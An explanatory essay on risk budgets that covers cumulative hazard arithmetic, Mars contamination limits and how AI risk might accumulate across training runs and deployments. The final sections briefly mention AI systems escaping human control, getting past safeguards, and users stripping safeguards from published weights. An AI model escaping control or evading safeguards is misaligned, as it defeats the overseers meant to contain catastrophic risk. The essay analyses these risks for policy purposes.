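Chances of survival multiply. If two independent activities each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the world gets through both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If p is the probability that an activity causes a catastrophe, then −ln(1 − p) adds across independent activities. The sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is

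P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula also covers a danger that continues over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and summing it over time gives H. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard |
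| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.105 |
| 40% | 0.511 |
| 75% | 1.386 |

To divide a 10% budget among ten equal activities, a regulator would give each a cumulative hazard of 0.0105, or a probability of 1.05%. Giving each activity 1% would be simpler and nearly as good, since the total would come to 9.6%. Companies could also trade their shares, as they trade tonnes of carbon, because any two sets of independent activities with the same total cumulative hazard have the same probability of causing a catastrophe.

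Engineers who program machines to avoid collisions already divide risk among the steps of a journey, usually by treating the total as the sum of the steps' risks. They rely on Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the inequality to split an overall risk limit among many constraints. The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent, so adding their probabilities never understates the total risk.

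Adding the probabilities can greatly overstate the total risk, though. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) explains that the sum is exact when no two failures can happen together, and least accurate when one failure always brings all the others. The error hardly matters for the engineers, who typically cap the total below 1% and whose machines seldom fail at every step for the same reason. It matters a great deal when the risks are larger or the failures share causes.

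### Independent risks and shared causes

Suppose a regulator is considering twenty activities and correctly estimates that each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding these probabilities gives 100%. If the activities are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%.

Suppose instead that all twenty activities rely on the same safety method, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. Each activity has a 50% chance of ending in disaster if the method is flawed, and no chance if it is sound. The first activity still carries a 5% risk, but the total risk cannot exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the method is sound.

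Surviving the first activity also lowers the estimated risk of the second. Out of 1,000 worlds, 100 have the flawed method, and the first activity ends 50 of them. Of the 950 left, 50 still have the flaw, and the second activity ends about 25. The risk of the second activity is therefore 25 in 950, or 2.6%.

| Activity | Independent: total so far | Shared flaw: risk of this activity | Shared flaw: total so far |
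| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.01% | 9.99% |
| 20 | 64.2% | Almost zero | Just under 10% |

Adding up the risk of each activity would work badly here. If the regulator counted each activity as 0.051, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to 5%, a 10% budget would run out after two activities. That limit is right if the risks are independent. With the shared flaw, the regulator could have approved all twenty activities, or two thousand, and stayed within the budget. The 5% estimate was correct in both cases, so the regulator also needs to know whether the risks are independent.

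The regulator could instead deduct from the budget each activity's risk given that all the earlier ones were safe. These amounts add up correctly, to no more than 0.105 in the shared-flaw case. But the first activity would use almost half of the budget and the fifth about 3%, although they are identical, so everyone would want to go later. Carbon budgets avoid this problem because the order of emissions hardly matters.

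Limiting the number of activities also does little to reduce the risk from a shared flaw. Cutting the number from twenty to five lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 64% to 23% if the risks are independent, but only from 10% to 9.7% if the activities share the flaw. The regulator would do much better to look for the flaw before the first activity.

Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a risk that people have taken and survived leaves nothing behind. Recording it still helps people keep to the total they accepted at the start. A government that instead reset its budget after each success, and allowed itself a fresh 10% every decade, would run a total risk of 65% over a century. Survival can justify revising only the estimate of the risks still to come.

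### What survivors can learn

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survival can be poor evidence of safety, because nobody can find in the historical record a catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence. They imagine a giant volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period, which humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption that humanity survives. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors therefore contains an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their record. The paper concludes that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for disasters that would certainly kill everyone.

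If they are right, the drop from 5% to 2.6% in the shared-flaw example is suspect, because nobody would be alive after a disaster to revise the estimate upwards.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened to Earth. Jill sees Earth's long history without a fatal eruption and reasonably infers that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, so he should infer the same. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes how much rarer eruptions would look to survivors than they are if their true chance were 50%. But long survival is itself evidence that the true chance is lower, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

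Thomas has the better argument, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on the evidence they could have had. Still, his opponents' worry has led to some ingenious checks. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate how often cosmic disasters sterilise them. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late, so they put the rate at no more than about one per billion years.

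Survivors still have to be careful. In the shared-flaw example they learn quickly, because a flawed method would probably have failed within a few attempts, but smaller risks take much longer to rule out. Suppose someone thinks a series of independent activities is equally likely to carry no risk or a 5% risk each time. After twenty safe activities, the 5% hypothesis still has a 26% chance of being true. We also can't infer much about the next activity from a safe record unless that activity resembles the earlier ones.

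### The counterpart of net zero

Just as any steady flow of emissions eventually exhausts a carbon budget, any constant hazard rate makes catastrophe certain in the long run. A rate of 0.01 a month gives a 70% chance of catastrophe over ten years and 99.8% over fifty.

A risk budget can avoid this by covering only a limited period. For example, a 10% budget for fifty years allows a constant hazard rate of about 0.2% a year. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) describes a more flexible cap for machines, ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance for a task and δ is an additional allowance for each unit of time T. This works for a task that ends, but over an unlimited period the cap grows past 100% unless δ is zero.

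Without an end date, the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total within the budget, though it never has to reach zero. If it is 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total still grows without limit, although it takes about 21,000 centuries to use up a 10% budget. If it falls with the square of time instead, to a quarter in the second century and a ninth in the third, the total never exceeds about 1.6%. The "net" in net zero has no equivalent here, because carbon removal can offset emissions, but a safety measure can at best reduce a hazard to zero.

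In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to the risk of existential catastrophe over humanity's whole future. An existential catastrophe is extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security*, he argues that humanity needs to "set a strict risk budget over our entire future" and treat it as a "non-renewable resource".

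Ord notes that at a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The arithmetic is the same as for cutting emissions by a fixed percentage each year. Dividing the first century's risk by the rate of decline gives a total risk of 1% / 0.1 = 10%. The exact figure is slightly lower, at 9.5%, because the chances of surviving each century multiply.

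Ord thinks such a decline may take less effort than it seems, because institutions built now could lower the risk in many later centuries, and because the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out. The post points out that a constant risk could also keep the total low for a very long time if it were small enough. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total over a trillion years would be about 1%.

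### Why the hazard might fall

This arithmetic gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, look for a reason in economics. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If people stopped developing technology at a level that carried any danger, the hazard rate would stay constant and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it reduces the total risk if the most advanced levels are safe enough for that total to be finite.

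Their main model explains why those levels might be safe. New technology raises both the hazard rate and the amount people can consume, and people can lower the hazard rate by giving up some consumption. A poor society has urgent uses for its income and accepts the danger. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

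Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2^γ. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off and catastrophe is certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to time, which is still too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. The hazard rate adds up to a finite total over time only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. In their illustration, the hazard rate is now 0.1% a year, starts to fall in about 25 years, and leaves a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Even in this hopeful case, the 35% chance of catastrophe is more than three times a 10% budget.

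The model also assumes that governments balance consumption against safety as well as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures instead improve on a fixed schedule while technology speeds up, a total risk that would have been finite can become infinite. If the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than living with existing ones, faster progress may raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

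### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall nearly far enough. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. If the risk stays at r per century, humanity can expect (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is only four if r is 20%. Preventing a catastrophe this century then gains little, because another one will probably follow soon.

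Reducing risk now has enormous value only if the present danger is brief and later centuries are very safe. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20% in both this century and the next. The action is worth 160 centuries of human life if the risk after that is 0.01% a century, but only 1.6 if it is 1%. He compares short and long periods of danger to facing a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend and for a year. Someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do today.

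He thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are too weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

Thorstad takes the economic argument more seriously. He criticised an early version by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. The 2024 model partly meets this objection, because in it new technology raises the hazard rate unless people give up consumption for safety. His other objection still applies. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it, and actual spending will probably fall short of what the model assumes.

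Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one very capable system in charge of preventing catastrophes. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of his work, calls this a large gap.

Other critics argue that he is too sure. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, his conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. The shared-flaw example supports them, because the probability of survival can't fall below the probability that the danger is absent, however long the series. If there is a 20% chance that the hazard rate soon falls to almost nothing, humanity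 has nearly a 20% chance of a very long future.

That is a good reply on the value of reducing risk, but it doesn't justify a budget like Ord's. Keeping the total risk over all time below 10% requires at least 90% confidence that the hazard rate will fall fast enough, and neither the economic model nor Thorstad's critics come close to supporting that level of confidence. A budget for a fixed period doesn't require it, but if the hazard rate is still high when the period ends, people will have to decide whether to accept another budget.

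## A probability budget that was tried: contamination of Mars

A spacecraft can carry microbes from Earth to Mars. If they grew and spread there, nobody could undo the contamination, and biologists might never be sure whether any life they found was native. In the 1960s, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, therefore capped the total probability of contaminating Mars at 1 in 1,000 for the years in which biologists expected to search it for life. Countries received shares of this budget and divided them among their missions. COSPAR abandoned the system in 1984, and in 2026 NASA proposed reviving the calculations behind it.

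### The cap and its division

COSPAR's first limits, set at a 1964 meeting in Florence, applied to each spacecraft separately. A craft meant to land had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living microbe. An unsterilised craft meant to fly past or orbit could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet.

In 1969, COSPAR agreed to cap the overall chance of contaminating a planet at 1 in 1,000 "during the period of biological exploration", according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), a report by NASA's scientific advisers. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* gives 1988 as the planned end of that period. The end date made the cap easier to meet, because Mars needed protection only until biologists had examined it.

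The United States and the Soviet Union were each allowed a 4.4 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, and all other countries together were allowed 1.2 in 10,000 (Meltzer 2011, *When Biospheres Collide*). This was close to what climate policy calls grandfathering, because the two countries already sending craft to the planets got 88% of the total.

A quarantine officer at NASA divided the American share among missions, and a contractor kept a running total of the risk that past flights had used up. In *Planetary Quarantine*, the agency's Lawrence Hall lists an allowance of 4.5 in 100,000 for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, and 1 in 10,000 for each of the two Viking missions, which landed in 1976. Each Viking allowance had started at 7.2 in 100,000, and Meltzer reports that it was raised because earlier Mariner missions had succeeded.

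Reallocation of this kind can break the cap, even though it looks sensible. Resetting a risk budget after each success does the same. The Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975) calls such reallocation wrong.

COSPAR also had no power to enforce the shares. Tennen describes its rules as scientific self-regulation without the force of law. In 2017 a United Nations committee recognised COSPAR's policy as a reference standard but did not make it a legal requirement, according to IDA, an American research institute.

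### Sixty landers and thirty other missions

The 1964 limits grew out of a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. They wanted biologists to have a 99.9% chance of completing 1,200 experiments on Mars before any contamination happened. At 20 experiments per lander, this would take 60 landers, and they expected another 30 missions to fly past or orbit the planet. They divided the remaining 0.1% chance of contamination equally between the landers as a group and the other missions.

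Sagan and Coleman put the chance that a microbe released on Mars would survive, grow and spread at 1 in 100. If each lander releases m living microbes on average, the risk from all 60 is 60 × m × 0.01. Setting this equal to 0.0005 gives m = 0.00083, or one microbe for every 1,200 landers. The calculation treated any accidental crash by an unsterilised craft as contamination, so each of the other 30 missions could have a crash risk of at most 0.0005/30, or 1 in 60,000.

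*Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) reports that each COSPAR expert present then gave a best estimate for every factor, and that the group settled on 1 in 10,000 for landers. The Soviet member was ill and did not attend.

Under the resulting limits, and with Sagan and Coleman's figures for growth and for the number of missions, the 60 landers would have contributed 0.00006 to the total risk and the 30 other missions 0.0009. Landers accounted for only about 6% of the permitted risk, even though they faced by far the most expensive precautions.

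*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written under a NASA contract after a meeting in December 1965, traces the imbalance to the assumed number of landers. Sagan and Coleman's full equation allowed for failed experiments, so it required hundreds of landers. COSPAR's limits fitted a programme of about 555 lander launches in roughly a decade. For a more plausible 30 landers, the limit on each could have been about twenty times looser.

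The critique also suggested that NASA stop counting microbes on each craft, since an accurate count would add little when every other factor was a rough guess. Engineers could instead assume that the whole lander was made of garden soil and bake it for as long as that would require.

The two Viking landers were the only American spacecraft to land on Mars before 1988. Dividing a risk budget in advance requires forecasting how many activities will share it, and this forecast was wrong by more than a factor of ten.

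### One lander's allowance

For a single mission, NASA multiplied the number of microbes by the chance that each would get through every stage between the clean room and growth on Mars:

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

P_c is the probability of contamination. N₀ is the number of microbes on board before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that survives it. P_S is the chance that a microbe survives the journey and entry into the atmosphere. P_I is the chance that the craft, or the relevant part of it, reaches the surface. P_R is the chance that the microbe escapes into the environment, and P_g is the chance that it then grows.

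A Viking lander could carry 300,000 bacterial spores after assembly and cleaning. Baking it reduced this number by a factor of 10,000, to 30. In the worst case, all 30 would have reached the Martian soil alive, so P_S, P_I and P_R would all equal 1. The table shows the chance of contamination in this case for different values of P_g, assuming that each spore's fate is independent. Viking's allowance was 0.01%.

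| Chance that one spore grows | With baking | Without baking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000003% | 0.003% |

Baking changes whether the lander meets its allowance only if P_g is between about 1 in 3 billion and 1 in 300,000. If P_g is higher, the lander fails even after baking, and if it is lower, the lander passes without it. NASA therefore needed a fairly good estimate of P_g to know whether baking was necessary and whether it was sufficient.

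Engineers could measure some of the other factors. They injected bacteria into rocket engines and counted how many survived the firing. They also smashed and sandblasted contaminated pellets of spacecraft material to see how many microbes escaped. Even the count of microbes on board was uncertain, because laboratory cultures can miss 99% of them.

Nobody could measure the probability that microbes from Earth would grow on Mars, and the National Research Council reports that estimates varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. In the early 1960s L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory put the probability at about 1, based on tests in simulated Martian conditions. Sagan and Coleman used 1 in 100. In 1970 the US Space Science Board recommended 1 in 10,000. By 1978, after Viking, a committee of the National Research Council had lowered the estimate to less than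 1 in 10 billion for the surface outside the polar regions and 1 in 10 million for the polar caps.

Some of this reflected new evidence, because the Viking landers had sent back the first substantial measurements from the surface. But the 1978 committee still reached its figures by judgement, and offered them "reluctantly" and only because COSPAR's rules required a number. Engineers cannot use a budget to decide what to do when its estimates are uncertain by a factor of billions. By comparison, the likely range for the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide spans a factor of a little over two.

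### Microbes that share a planet

The formula treats each microbe's chance of growing on Mars as independent of the others', so a better estimate of P_g would not have fixed it. Harrison and North (1973) pointed out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, a Stanford Research Institute paper presented at a NASA seminar, that all the microbes land on the same planet. If Mars is too hostile for one of them, it is probably too hostile for the rest.

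In their extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars suits every microbe from Earth, and otherwise it kills them all. The chance of contaminating the planet is then 1 in 10,000 whether one microbe is released or a billion. They thought the truth lay between this case and full independence between microbes.

A simple version of the middle case gives a 1 in 100 chance that Mars can support Earth microbes, and each microbe a 1 in 100 chance of growing there if so. A single microbe's chance is still 1 in 10,000. Thirty microbes give a risk of 0.26%, close to the 0.3% in the table. But 300,000 microbes give a risk of only 1%, whereas the table lists contamination as almost certain. Baking the lander therefore cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was, a much smaller reduction than the table suggests.

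Harrison and North found a second dependence that has the opposite effect. A crash would release many more microbes than a soft landing, and it might also happen far from the intended site, perhaps nearer the poles, where scientists thought liquid water was most likely. The largest releases would then tend to occur where microbes were most likely to grow, so multiplying the average number of microbes by the average chance of growth understates the risk.

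Both errors affect the whole budget as well as the single mission. A series of landers cannot pose more risk than the chance that Mars is habitable for their microbes, because every lander's risk depends on that same condition. Separate allowances for each lander may therefore add up to far more than the real risk. COSPAR, NASA and its contractors nevertheless widely accepted the formula when Harrison and North wrote, and used it to set Viking's sterilisation requirements.

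### The Soviet share

American scientists also doubted that the Soviet Union was keeping to its allowance. Murray, Davies and Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that no American precautions could bring the risk below the level that Soviet missions had already created. They wanted the Soviet Union to disclose how it had sterilised its planetary probes Zond 2 and Venus 3. COSPAR could then estimate how many microbes Soviet craft had delivered and would deliver, and the United States could limit its own contribution to a fixed fraction of that number. If the Soviets would not disclose this, they argued, NASA should allow itself cheaper methods of sterilisation.

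Their arithmetic is correct. If Soviet missions carried a 1% risk, an expensive cut in the American risk from 0.04% to 0.004% would lower the total only from about 1.04% to 1.004%. But their remedy would have abolished the cap, because the American allowance would grow as Soviet missions became less careful. They compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, which also depended on what both countries did.

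Sagan and colleagues disputed this paper and a companion that called the existing limits too strict given what scientists then knew about Mars. They calculated that a single microbe dividing once a month could, if nothing else held it back, multiply until Martian soil held as many microbes as the same amount of Earth's soil within ten years. They therefore argued that anyone who wanted looser standards should carry the burden of proof.

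That is a reasonable rule for an irreversible event, but it doesn't determine how much caution is enough. Sagan and colleagues thought several of the disputed probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. Raising three of them a hundredfold to be safe would make the limit a million times stricter.

### Categories in place of probabilities

By the mid-1970s, mission planners found the allowances hard to use. A spacecraft touring Jupiter's moons would make many manoeuvres over several years, each with a small risk of a crash. The Stanford Research Institute found no systematic way to divide a mission's allowance among them. It proposed giving contamination a penalty, which planners would weigh against the scientific value of each possible course. Ideally COSPAR would set the penalty. In the meantime, planners could adjust it until the best plan also met the existing cap, much as Britain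 derives its carbon value from its emissions targets.

In 1984, at NASA's suggestion, COSPAR replaced the overall limit with a simpler system that sorted missions into categories by destination and type. Missions to the Moon needed no precautions. Missions that flew past or orbited Mars had to limit the chance of a crash, and missions that landed there had to limit the microbes on board.

The National Research Council endorsed this change in 1992. It judged that estimating the chance of contaminating Mars was "difficult, if not impossible", and that the chance of growth was "so small as to be of no consequence". These judgements are in tension, since calling a probability negligible is a way of estimating it. The council still wanted landers kept clean, mainly so that scientists using later instruments would not mistake life from Earth for Martian life. COSPAR accepted this advice and allowed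 landers without life-detection instruments to carry as many spores as Viking did before it was baked, but required landers with such instruments to meet Viking's standard after baking.

The new rules still depend implicitly on an estimate of the chance that a spore will grow on Mars. A lander carrying the permitted 300,000 spores, all of which might escape, meets Viking's allowance only if each spore has less than a 1 in 3 billion chance of growing. The council's 2006 report acknowledges that any fixed cleaning standard implies a chance of growth in this way, although an engineer who follows the standard never sees the number.

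The rules also no longer set a fixed period. Biologists had not finished searching Mars by 1988, and a new period now starts with each launch. An orbiter, for example, has to stay in orbit for 50 years with a stated level of confidence. The rules don't add up the risks of successive missions, so the total can grow indefinitely.

### The proposed return

The categories work poorly for astronauts, who carry vast numbers of microbes and cannot be sterilized with heat. In January 2026, NASA's planetary protection office told a COSPAR panel in Athens that the current requirements are insufficient for crewed missions, very large robotic missions and missions that use Martian resources. Its presentation, *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026), proposes an updated version of the Viking calculation, with separate models of the atmosphere,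 the geology, the microbes and the spacecraft. The new calculation would also estimate how much contamination past missions have caused.

Some probability limits remain. COSPAR allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally contaminating the ocean of an icy moon, and NASA modelled this risk for its Europa Clipper mission.

For crewed missions to Mars, Benardini and colleagues leave the permitted probability unspecified. They also ask whether the period should be 50 years from launch, and suggest that scientists hold workshops on the chance of microbial growth, beginning with temperature and water. Better models of Martian winds should help to predict where microbes would go, but not whether they would multiply, which was the difficulty with the first budget. The proposal covers how to calculate a mission's risk, but not how countries would share a total.

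### Applying the lesson to AI

Nobody knows whether the 1969 cap was met, because a craft could have contaminated Mars without anyone noticing. An AI catastrophe would be easier to notice, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that a cap was being met. A programme with a total risk of 1 in 10 would have a 90% chance of ending without a catastrophe, compared with 99.9% for a programme with a total risk of 1 in 1,000.

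The growth factor also has a close counterpart in AI, which is the probability that a system outside human control would go on to cause a catastrophe. Developers can test how often a model gets past a safeguard, much as NASA tested how often microbes escaped from broken plastic, but they have no comparable test for this probability. If experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands, measuring the other probabilities precisely will not produce a usable budget.

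Mars stays the same between missions, so a measurement of water in its soil improves the contamination estimate for every later lander. A new AI system, however, may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. COSPAR could drop its cap partly because microbes from Earth had come to look very unlikely to grow on Mars, and because a mistake would have deprived biologists of a discovery rather than killed anyone. A government that found AI risk too hard to calculate could not drop its cap for those reasons.

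The argument by Murray and his co-authors applies to AI with few changes. A company that believes its rivals are careless can argue that its own restraint barely lowers the total risk, and it has far more money at stake than NASA did. An AI risk budget would need a way for each party to check what the others are doing, which COSPAR never had.

The most lasting product of the Mars budget was Viking's cleaning standard, which remained in use after the calculation behind it was dropped. Inspectors can count spores and check an oven's temperature without agreeing on the odds that a microbe would grow on Mars. An AI regulator could likewise use a risk budget to set technical requirements and enforce only those requirements. It should still publish the probabilities behind them so that others can tell when the requirements need to change.

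## Whether AI risk accumulates across training runs and deployments

Each mission counted against the Mars budget once, for the chance that it would contaminate the planet. An AI system would have to count against a risk budget when it is created and again for every month that someone runs it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum page *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth is exposed for a year longer. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and usually doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

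Training a system more capable than any before it adds step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the system will behave. The system then adds state hazard for as long as it runs, because each month brings more chances for it, or people misusing it, to cause a catastrophe. A pause in development prevents new step hazard, but existing systems continue to add state hazard.

### Adding the two hazards together

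The economist Li Gan combines them in one line:

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

H is the cumulative hazard and F is the capability of the best system. Both integrals run from F = 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to F = 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At each level, h(F) is the state hazard per month and t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability, so their product is the hazard from the time spent at that level. The step hazard, k(F), is the hazard from each unit of capability gained.

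Suppose a laboratory builds ten models in turn. Each advance adds a step hazard of 0.01, and each model adds a state hazard of 0.002 a month until the next one replaces it. If every model lasts one month, the step hazard totals 0.10 and the state hazard 0.02, which sum to 0.12, or an 11% probability of catastrophe. If progress is slower and every model lasts six months, the step hazard is still 0.10 but the state hazard rises to 0.12, which brings the sum to 0.22 and the probability to 20%.

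The step hazard stays the same only because the formula assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general rule, in which the hazard rate from developing technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time the advance takes. The total hazard therefore stays the same if ζ is 1, as in Gan's formula, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by 29% if ζ is one-half. A laboratory in a hurry has less time to test each model before building the next, which suggests that ζ is above 1, but nobody has measured it.

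The formula also excludes any risk beyond F = 1. Gan assumes the danger ends there, for example because a very capable AI that is still under human control helps to make its successors safe. If it doesn't end, the state hazard keeps growing for as long as anyone runs such systems.

### The same capability with different totals

Warming depends on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. For AI to have the same path independence, cumulative hazard would have to depend on the total capability gained, regardless of how developers reached it. Gan's scenario can test this because every path in the table ends at the same capability. The scenario starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, that going from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% probability of catastrophe.

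| Path | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 1.386 | 75% |
| Slower throughout, safety research achieves nothing | 1.63 | 80% |
| Slower mainly near the end, safety research achieves nothing | 2.50 | 92% |
| 12-month early pause, safety research achieves nothing | 1.21 | 70% |
| 12-month early pause, safety research works | 0.511 | 40% |

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down throughout only adds state hazard. In the scenario, a laboratory at full speed spends half its computing power on making models more capable. Cutting that share to 7.7% lengthens the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe to about 80%. Making the laboratory do its research with models 21 months out of date slows it most near the end. This is worse than slowing down throughout, because the laboratory spends the extra time with its most dangerous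 models.

The early pause lowers the risk even when nobody learns anything from it. The laboratory's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage removes 0.201. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after month 12.8, when the existing model is already dangerous to keep running. The benefit also depends on ζ being close to 1. If haste makes each advance more dangerous, catching up could add more risk than the pause removed.

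Successful safety research reduces the risk from every later model. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, 35.6% of that hazard is left, so it falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Keeping the first, relatively weak model in use for another year adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. In this version, computing power does not grow during the pause, so all of the improvement comes from research.

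Gan chose the productivity of safety research in the model so that an early pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, about what enforced risk limits could achieve. The calculation shows how productive the research would have to be for that judgement to be right. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk much lower, at 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, equally productive research would cut it to about 4%.

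The timing of the research also matters. In the scenario, each month of pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117, but a pause that begins after month 15.9 increases it, because little hazard then remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge no longer applies to the final models, a year-long pause reduces the hazard most when it starts in month 9 rather than on the first day.

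Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also tends to favour a late pause. In many of the cases he considers, the best course is to develop very capable AI quickly and then wait briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He asks what would be best for people alive today, so he counts deaths from disease and ageing during a delay as a harm, which a budget for catastrophic risk would not include. Still, his answer and Gan's both depend on how quickly safety improves.

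Safety research, if it works, reduces the danger of each unit of capability. In the scenario, one year of it cuts the hazard from the same gain in capability by 63%. By contrast, research on solar panels may reduce the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit, but each tonne still warms the planet by about as much as before.

A budget stated in cumulative hazard, H, would still be path-independent, because H alone determines the probability of catastrophe. But a laboratory cannot look up how much hazard it is about to add, only how much computing power it will use and how many months it will run a model. For carbon, the TCRE converts tonnes into degrees at a nearly constant rate. The rate at which computing power or months convert into hazard is not constant, and safety research aims to change it.

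### What people can take back

The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, but a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can switch it off. That ends the state hazard unless the model has escaped or someone has stolen a copy. Such models are more like methane, which is short-lived in the atmosphere. A regulator could limit how dangerous the systems in use at any one time may be, and unlike a carbon budget, that limit would not be used up.

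Publishing a model's weights is different because anyone can then download, copy and run them on their own computers, and users with some skill can remove the safeguards through further training. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can delete its own copy but not the others.

Suppose a model adds a state hazard of 0.001 a month. If the developer withdraws it after a year, the total hazard is 0.012. If the developer publishes the weights, and they stay available and just as dangerous for twenty years, the total is 0.24, which corresponds to a 21% probability of catastrophe. If better defences instead halve the danger of those weights every year, the total over all time is only 0.017, not much more than for the withdrawn model.

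A risk budget would have to count the full risk of a release on the day of publication, using a forecast of how defences will improve over decades. This is harder than counting a tonne of carbon dioxide, whose effect on temperature soon levels off. A published model adds to the chance of a catastrophe each year that it stays dangerous, so the probability that it has caused one keeps rising.

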